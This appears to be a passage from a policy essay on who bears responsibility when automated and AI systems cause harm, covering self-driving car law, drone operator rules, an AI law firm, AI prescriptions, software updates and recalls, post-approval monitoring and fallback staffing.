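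An earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, covers compensation. Under it, the insurer of a car that causes an accident while driving itself generally pays the victim. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. An injured cyclist doesn't have to prove that the software was defective.

Most of this scheme is not yet in force. The transport secretary can't authorise any vehicle until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles. The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation paper from June, contains a draft statement that would require cars to be as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and leaves the details of authorisation to a later consultation. The public could comment until 9 September, according to the UK government's *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026). The government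 aims to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

A separate permit for driverless passenger services became available in May 2026, but London's first robotaxis, from Uber and the British company Wayve, don't use it. They run under ordinary private hire licences, which require a human driver (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*). When the service opened in September, the driver sat ready to intervene (Associated Press, 2026, *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets as Europe weighs more*).

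The permit could help with duties that the driving test leaves out. The government issues it, but only if Transport for London, the city's transport authority, consents. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) urges the authority to require clear plans for accessibility, passengers' safety and dealing with the emergency services. The committee heard no convincing proposal for protecting a passenger who is assaulted or falls ill, and the cars on trial could not carry wheelchairs. Transport for London had not said when it would publish its guidance on consent. Until it publishes the guidance, a company can't know which of these duties it will have to take on.

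### Drones without pilots in the United States

American drone law is moving responsibility from individuals to organisations. The current rules, Part 107, require a certified remote pilot. In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108 for drones that fly beyond their operator's sight, and it contains no such requirement, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. The final text has not yet been published, and the legal deadline is 7 December. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported on 3 December that the White House had been reviewing the final version since July.

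According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, a proposed rule would require organisations to have a permit for lower-risk drone flights or a certificate for riskier ones, such as those with larger drones or fleets. Certificate holders would also need a training programme and a safety management system. The rule, as quoted by Commercial UAV News, would require every operator to have "an operations supervisor responsible for the overall safety of the operation". Certificate holders would also have flight coordinators, who oversee the drones and intervene if necessary.

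Neither would need a pilot's certificate. Security officials could check a coordinator's fingerprints, but the FAA would not test her knowledge of flying. It would approve the operator's training programme instead, and could suspend the operator if the staff fell short.

An article in Commercial UAV News defends this by arguing that a pilot would only delay decisions when software is tracking thousands of fast-moving objects. That is a good reason not to have a person steer each drone, but it also means a coordinator can rarely prevent a collision. She can do more about slower problems, such as an approaching storm, because she has time to ground the fleet. How much she can do also depends on how many drones she watches. The FAA would consider plans to fly several at once case by case.

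The operator would take on only some of the pilot's old duties. Approved data companies could help keep drones apart, and other pilots would take on some of the duty to avoid collisions. As Ryan describes the proposal, crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position would sometimes have to give way to drones, though not around airports or over the most densely populated areas. Someone flying an old light aircraft may struggle to see a small drone in time to give way. The FAA reopened public comments on the right-of-way part of the proposed rule in January 2026, and government auditors later found gaps in its planning for how drones and crewed aircraft would avoid each other.

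Holding the operator responsible still makes sense, because the operator decides where the drones fly, how many to launch and how many people watch them. Its records must name the staff assigned to each flight, so investigators will know whom to question after an accident. But an operations supervisor who wants to cancel a day's deliveries will have to tell her own employer, and she may lack the standing of a pilot whose authority comes from the law.

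### A law firm that runs on AI

In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, announced that it had authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that provides its legal services through AI. The firm helps small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. Its software drafts letters and court documents and guides the client as far as the trial.

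The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) authorised Garfield.Law as a firm and did not license its software. English law reserves certain legal work, including the conduct of litigation, for authorised people and firms. Garfield.Law took on the same obligations as any other firm, and its named solicitors remain accountable for what the system produces. Before approving it, the SRA asked how the firm would check its work, protect confidential information, avoid conflicts of interest and deal with invented facts. The software may not propose case law, an area where language models had a record of making up citations, and it needs the client's approval before each step.

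This arrangement puts responsibility close to the people who can prevent mistakes. Philip Young, a solicitor who co-founded the firm, helped design the system and can change it or turn it off. A solicitor at a large firm who uses a system bought from a vendor would have much less control, even if the regulator held both solicitors equally accountable.

Prices limit how much checking the solicitors can do. At launch, a polite letter asking a debtor to pay cost £2. If a solicitor's time costs £60 an hour, two minutes of checking uses up the whole fee. Young said at the time that he was checking every output but planned to move to sampling. For most letters, his accountability will then depend on how well he has set up the system and the sampling.

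The firm's clients have some protection if he gets this wrong. The SRA requires a law firm that is a limited company to carry insurance of at least £3 million per claim, which is far more than anyone is likely to lose over a £10,000 debt. A fault that affected many clients could be harder to cover, because insurers can treat some related claims as one. If 1,000 clients each lost £10,000 and the insurer could combine their claims, £3 million of insurance would leave £7 million uncovered. But a court might well decide that separate clients' debts are unrelated, and then the limit would apply to each client's claim.

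### Insurance for AI prescriptions

Doctronic, whose software renews prescriptions in Utah, says it has malpractice insurance that covers the software much as a policy would cover a doctor. As long as physicians approve every renewal, an injured patient may also be able to hold the reviewing physician responsible. Once physicians review only a sample, no physician will have approved most renewals, and injured patients will depend more on the company and its insurer.

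An insurer can also encourage safety by charging more for risky software or refusing to cover it. However, it needs to know how often the software causes harm. Doctronic charged patients $4 for a renewal at launch. If a serious claim costs $500,000, a single claim in 125,000 renewals would use up all the fees:

$500,000 ÷ $4 = 125,000

By the rule of three, ruling out a rate that high would take about 375,000 renewals without a claim. The insurer must therefore set its first premiums largely by judgement. Because of common-mode failures, it also can't assume that claims will arrive separately. And money doesn't replace a doctor's duty to notice that a patient is getting worse.

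### What clinicians think of the blame

In *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 136 American clinicians who prescribe drugs, three-quarters of them physicians. No more than about 5% supported letting AI start a drug or renew a high-risk one without a clinician's sign-off. Support was highest, at 23.5%, for letting AI renew low-risk drugs for patients without complex conditions, which is close to what Utah allows.

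About 67% said they would not permit AI to prescribe unless it passed a case to a clinician whenever its confidence fell below a set level. That confidence would have to be calibrated, so that decisions made with 90% confidence are right about nine times in ten. Only 5.3% wanted AI companies to be mainly responsible for setting the level.

The researchers then described four cases in which an AI agent issued a new prescription and the patient had a serious reaction. The agent's confidence was either low or high. It either acted alone without reporting its confidence or reported it to a clinician, who agreed with the prescription. Respondents rated the responsibility of the developer, regulator, health system, clinician and patient, each from 0 to 5.

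On average, respondents held the three organisations more responsible than the two individuals in all four cases. The gap was smallest when an unsure agent had asked a clinician, who then agreed. When the agent had acted alone, respondents blamed its developer 0.29 points more if the agent had been highly confident. When a clinician had agreed, respondents blamed the clinician slightly less (0.16 points) if the agent had been highly confident.

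These results are weaker evidence about doctors' liability than they look. The average for individuals includes the patient, whom respondents blamed least even though the patient had consented to the agent's use, and this lower score can hide a high one for the clinician. Clinicians also learned how confident the agent was only in the cases where one of them approved the prescription, so respondents may have blamed the clinician for approving it, regardless of what they thought about transparency. Most respondents worked in one university hospital system, and clinicians have an interest in blaming someone else.

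The survey is more convincing as evidence of what clinicians fear. When asked what AI developers were overlooking, many clinicians said they would get the blame for the software's mistakes. One wrote, "If providers are taking liability, they should be compensated". LaRocco and colleagues argue that liability may fall on clinicians who can no longer control what happens to the patient.

One proposal is to divide responsibility according to why the agent was unsure. Sometimes the evidence supports two treatments about equally, and a doctor who picks one should answer for the choice. At other times the agent has seen too few similar patients, and the developer should answer if it failed to recognise that limit. When the case itself was ambiguous, 71% of clinicians wanted the agent to list the competing options. When the agent lacked experience, only 37% did, while 47% wanted the clinical data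 with no recommendation. The weakness of this plan is that the developer's own software would classify the uncertainty. The developer would save money if its software labelled inexperience as medical ambiguity, so someone independent would have to check the labels.

### Who can prevent the harm and who can pay

Responsibility does the most good when it falls on someone who can prevent the harm. It also has to fall on someone with enough money or insurance to compensate the victim, and this may be a different person.

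| Case | Who can prevent harm | Who can pay | Whether a supervisor can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| British self-driving cars | Mostly the developer | The car's insurer, which may recover the money | After a warning and time to prepare |
| American drones | The operator and its suppliers | The operator, if it has the funds or insurance | In slow problems, but rarely in a near-collision |
| Garfield.Law | The solicitors who run the system | The firm's compulsory insurance | Before a document goes out, if a solicitor reads it |
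| AI prescriptions in Utah | The company, and physicians in the cases they review | The company and its malpractice insurer | While physicians approve each renewal in advance |

Developers can correct a fault in every copy, which no supervisor can do. But they don't fully control how their systems are used. If a hospital connects a reliable AI system to an out-of-date drug database, or assigns one pharmacist to watch five wards, the hospital should answer for the result. Making the developer liable for everything would give the hospital less reason to be careful.

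A small developer may also go bankrupt after a single serious failure. The British requirement of good financial standing partly addresses this, as does compulsory insurance. A regulator should base the minimum cover on the largest number of patients a single fault could harm, since a limit designed for one doctor's mistakes may be far too low for a system used in 300 hospitals.

### Whether to keep a human signature

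There are good reasons to keep a named professional. She can lose her licence, which may make her more careful than a company that can treat a fine as a business expense. She can also refuse an order from her employer. The convention on safety at sea forbids a ship's owner to stop the master from making decisions needed to save lives, and a solicitor's duties to the court override a client's wishes. Software that its owner can reconfigure lacks this independence. Patients also benefit from having a person they can question.

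Critics reply that a signature often only determines who gets blamed. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a system they barely control, as the front of a car absorbs an impact. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash, but the software failed to identify her correctly. Investigators also criticised Uber's supervision of its safety drivers. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, but the safety driver, who had been looking away from the road, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She bore some of the blame, but her job was to watch a car that usually needed no help, and people are bad at that kind of monitoring.

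Blaming a supervisor who can't intervene may also keep good systems out of use. One clinician in the survey would never want AI if clinicians bore any responsibility for its mistakes. If the software made fewer errors than tired doctors do, that refusal would leave patients worse off.

A signature is therefore most useful when the signer has the information, time and authority to say no. Young, who signs at Garfield.Law, meets this test better than a doctor who approves 300 renewals in a morning. A signature can also cover the decision to use a system. A hospital's chief pharmacist could sign for how the hospital set up the night system, provided she can switch it off without asking the finance director.

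For individual orders, the hospital could borrow from the British rule for self-driving cars that need a person to take over. The on-call pharmacist would be responsible for an order only after the system had called her, shown her the patient's record and given her time to read it. If she didn't reply, the system would have to hold the order safely. If it sent her 40 orders in an hour after a coach crash, she would be responsible for those she had time to assess, and the hospital would be responsible for leaving the rest to one person.

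## Monitoring, updates and withdrawal after approval

The on-call pharmacist can take responsibility only for a system whose behavior she knows. A human colleague changes slowly, but a developer can update a model overnight, and it may behave differently in every hospital the next morning under the same name and login. The regulator therefore has to decide when an updated system still counts as the one it approved. It also needs in-service monitoring, which means collecting and reporting data on performance and incidents after approval, to check whether that decision was correct.

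### When an updated system is a new one

Aviation authorities sort changes by their effects. Under American rules, a change to an aircraft type is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability or anything else that matters to airworthiness. All other changes are major. For a minor change, the manufacturer can follow a method the FAA has already accepted, without first sending in its data. For a major change, such as a new engine, it must show the FAA that the aircraft still meets the rules. If a change is so extensive that the FAA would have to repeat nearly its whole investigation, the manufacturer needs a new type certificate.

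Somebody still has to recognise which changes matter. The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX as a change to a design from the 1960s. During development, Boeing raised the limit on how far the flight-control system involved in both crashes could move the tail at one time, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Some FAA staff who had assessed the earlier version didn't know about this change.

Medical regulators have tried approving changes in advance. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare's *Summary minutes* (2026) for March describe a predetermined change control plan as a proposal in which a manufacturer specifies the modifications it plans, how it will make and control them, and how it will assess their effects. The FDA issued guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024. If the FDA accepts a plan along with the device, the company can make the listed changes without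 applying again, as long as the device keeps its intended use. For example, the maker of a stroke detector might retrain it on images from a new brand of scanner, provided the detector still finds at least 95% of strokes in a fixed test.

Plans like this suit a product with one measurable output. A workshop in February 2026, reported in the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop*, considered how they might work for language models. A developer can change the underlying model, the workflow around it, the information it receives or its settings, and a change to one may alter the effect of the others. Applied to the night pharmacist's replacement, the participants' views would look roughly like this:

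| Change | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Rewording the instructions for messages to wards | Within the plan, if documented and results stay within set limits |
| Letting the system consult a new antibiotic policy | Needs a structured evaluation first |
| Switching to a new version of the underlying model | Usually outside the plan |
| Extending the service from adults to children | New assessment |
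| Reducing human review | Probably significant, but nobody agreed how to classify it |

Small changes can add up. Suppose the plan allows any update that lowers the share of bad orders caught by at most 0.2 percentage points. After twelve monthly updates, a system that once caught 98% could catch only 95.6%, and so miss more than twice as many, even though every update complied with the plan. The developer should therefore compare each new version with the one the regulator approved, as well as with the previous one.

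### How an improvement can harm another duty

In August 2025 Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users would do. Its cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, the software sometimes judged that a Waymo car stopped for a school bus was blocking it, and the car then drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's account, dates the first known case to 22 September. The corrected software reached the last car eight weeks later. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

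Better predictions and keeping out of a bus's way both improve a driver, but a re-test of only the prediction software might not have included a school bus.

The correction may not have worked either. According to The Robot Report, five of the violations recorded by the Austin school district happened after Waymo had assured the district that updates would solve the problem. In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the remedy was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated every car. NHTSA has not yet established the cause, and some of the later cases may involve a different fault.

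On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes near San Francisco. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to software that failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards, or both. An update can disrupt how a system prioritises its duties even if it still performs each one as well as before.

### Re-testing the whole role

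A re-test should therefore cover every cell assigned to the system in the hospital's table, including those the developer didn't mean to change. It should include nights when duties conflict and every incident the system has caused. Some cases should be new to the developer. The hospital will have to update its cases as its drugs and patients change, but it should keep the old set so it can compare new results with old ones.

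Marking only the decisions on which the old and new versions differ can avoid most of the work. Suppose both versions run through the same 1,000 simulated nights, making 200 decisions a night, and differ on 1% of them. A pharmacist who spends two minutes on each of those 2,000 decisions needs about 67 hours, whereas marking all 200,000 would take more than 6,600. She would learn whether the update made the decisions better or worse, but not how many mistakes the two versions share.

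Language models can give different answers to the same question, so the hospital should first run the old version twice. If the two runs differ in 0.8% of cases, most of the differences between versions may be chance. An early difference can also change everything that follows, and she would then have to judge the rest of that night as a whole.

After the simulated nights, the new version could process real orders alongside the old one without acting on them, and then take over in a few hospitals before the rest. Staff habits need attention too. If the old version phoned the ward about every urgent order and the new one sends a message, a nurse who expects a call may miss the message.

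Re-testing an update takes time, which is a problem when the update fixes something dangerous. The regulator could let the developer install an urgent fix immediately but require people to take back the affected duties until the re-test is finished.

### Lighter review for good records

Repeated reviews are expensive even for careful companies. In February 2026 the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare discussed "earned autonomy", under which a manufacturer with a strong record of responsible practice might get a quicker review before selling a new product. The chair stressed that the idea was theoretical and not under active development. Members disagreed about its merits, but thought earned autonomy would depend on how well the company monitored its products in use.

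A company that finds its own faults quickly and reports them gives a regulator a reason to ask for less paperwork. But its record is mostly evidence about the company, and the regulator also needs evidence about the new version. Waymo has a strong injury record and detected the first school-bus case itself, but it had still released the update that caused the problem. Earned autonomy could also tempt a company to hide bad news to keep its status. To discourage this, a regulator could remove that status for late or incomplete reports, but not for a prompt report of a serious fault.

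In its final recommendations in September, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI called for continuous monitoring in real use, safety information that the public can search, and stronger enforcement powers (MHRA, *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*, 2026). HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* adds that the commission wants fines for manufacturers who break the law and a way for the regulator to authorise changes in advance.

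### What monitoring has to record

Most incident systems collect reports of things that went wrong. When nobody does a task that the role requires, there may be no event to report.

| What to record | Example from the night pharmacy | How the count can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | A patient receives the wrong dose | Nobody may notice |
| Duties left undone | A patient's kidneys begin to fail and nobody reviews the drugs | The system's log has no entry |
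| Near misses | A nurse stops a wrong dose at the bedside | A fall may mean that nurses have stopped checking |
| Escalations | The system wakes the on-call pharmacist | Fewer calls may mean better judgement or overconfidence |
| Complaints from colleagues | A ward says the system's answers come too late | Staff may work around the system without complaining |

The hospital needs a source other than the system's own log to count the duties the system failed to do. Each morning, the hospital could search the blood results for patients whose kidney function fell overnight, then check whether the system had acted. If 24 patients needed a review and the system arranged 18, it missed a quarter of them, however good those 18 reviews were. A public body that responded to the British commission's call for evidence similarly asked for analysis of false negatives and near misses (MHRA, 2026).

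The people who supervise the AI also need monitoring. Participants in the MHRA workshop suggested tracking how long clinicians spend reviewing the AI's work and how often they give feedback, since a drop in these figures might mean that clinicians have begun to trust it too much. It might also mean that the work has become easier, so the hospital would still need to plant some errors to see whether clinicians catch them.

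People outside the company often see things that are missing from the company's own records, as the Austin school district did. They are more likely to keep reporting if someone tells them what happened as a result of their last report. Commissioners discussed improving this feedback to clinicians, according to the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare's *National AI Commission 3rd meeting public minutes*.

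Different hospitals also need to send their reports to the same place. If a fault causes a serious error on one night in 1,000, a single hospital will see the error about once in three years and may attribute it to bad luck. Across 300 hospitals, the error will happen about twice a week.

All this reporting costs money and staff time. Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025) proposes concentrating extra monitoring on AI devices whose output is unpredictable and could seriously harm patients. Many simple tools would avoid the extra monitoring, but a system that runs a pharmacy overnight would clearly qualify for it.

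### Suspending every copy at once

In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, citing an unreasonable risk to the public and accusing the company of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise then grounded its driverless cars everywhere (Hull and Welch, 2023, *GM's Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles*). General Motors gave up the robotaxi business the following year.

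When California barred Waymo from freeways in November 2026 for entering construction zones, it only added a restriction to the company's permit, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) quotes the terms, which keep the restriction in place until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. The ban did not affect city streets, where Sataua reports that Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week.

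This response is sensible if the fault is confined to that column. Waymo's next recalls, one for how its cars handle closed freeway lanes and one for how they obey police at intersections, covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The second recall followed a collision after something briefly blocked the car's view of an officer directing it, which can happen on any street. When Waymo announced the recalls, it had already updated the software for intersections but was still working on a remedy for the closed lanes (*Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, Claims Journal, 2026).

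Regulators can also stop a system from spreading. On 31 March 2026, more than a hundred of Baidu's robotaxis froze at once in Wuhan, trapping some passengers for up to two hours, according to Fortune (2026). China then suspended Baidu's service in Wuhan and stopped issuing new permits nationwide, according to a Bloomberg News report that Reuters couldn't confirm (*China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports*, 2026). Halting new permits lets existing services elsewhere keep running, but it also holds back competitors whose cars had no such fault.

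Hospital wards can't replace a pharmacist as easily as taxi passengers can usually find another way home. If a board suspends one pharmacist out of a hundred, the others can cover the work by each working about 1% more. But if a regulator suspended an AI system that filled 300 ten-hour night posts, hospitals would need 300 pharmacists that evening and about 640 to cover the posts all year. Each post takes 3,650 hours a year, and a full-time pharmacist works 1,700.

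Participants in the MHRA workshop warned that returning to work without AI may be unrealistic once staffing and routines have changed. Going back to an earlier version of the AI is easier, provided the developer has kept one that still works with the hospital's software. Doing so would probably have stopped Waymo's school-bus fault, which arrived with the August 2025 release. It would have helped less with the construction-zone fault, because that recall covered Waymo's fifth-generation system as far back as March 2022.

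### Whether people can still do the work

Even if the hospital can find pharmacists, they may be out of practice. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had started using AI to highlight possible growths in the bowel. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The true fall could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

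The comparison over time was not randomised, so something other than the use of AI may have changed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382, which could have left the doctors tired. Even with AI, the detection rate was 25.3%, lower than before AI arrived, which suggests that workload or a different mix of patients explains part of the fall. Three months is also a short time for losing a skill. The study gives good reason to measure what happens to staff, but it is weak evidence of how much skill they lose.

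Some skills may last longer than others. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with varying amounts of automation switched off. The pilots' hand-flying was mostly sound, but they had more trouble recognising instrument failures and keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. If pharmacists are similar, one who returns after a year may still calculate a dose correctly but be slower to see which of forty orders is dangerous.

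The Polish doctors were still performing colonoscopies and the pilots were still flying, but a pharmacist whose post no longer exists may do no night work at all, and new graduates may never learn it.

### What a fallback plan needs

A hospital should have a fallback plan before the system starts work, because afterwards there will be fewer people to write the plan or carry it out. The plan has to state who can switch the system off, who takes over and how soon they can arrive, and it has to cover the time until they do. If the on-call pharmacist lives 40 minutes away, the site manager needs to know which drugs nurses may give without a check and which orders must wait. Whoever takes over needs a list of unfinished work, including anything the system has told the wards to expect, and must be able to read it without the system.

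The hospital can't rely on backup staff whom other hospitals will need at the same time. If 30 hospitals list the same staffing agency, a failure that hits all their AI systems at once will leave most of them without cover. A second AI system is a useful reserve only if it doesn't depend on the same underlying model or drug database as the first.

Regular practice would test whether the plan still works. If two pharmacists each worked one night a month without the system, people would cover 24 nights a year, or about 7%. The hospital would have to pay for those nights, but it could use them to make a new comparison between the system and a person, and it might discover duties that nobody had done since the post was removed. Some switch-offs should be unannounced, with a second pharmacist on standby in case the first can't cope.

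The regulator can limit the number of posts a system holds to the number that people could take back if the system were suspended. A region with 60 pharmacists who are available and fit to return to night shifts could cover about 28 posts during a long suspension. A developer that wanted its system to hold 100 posts could pay to keep more pharmacists in practice.
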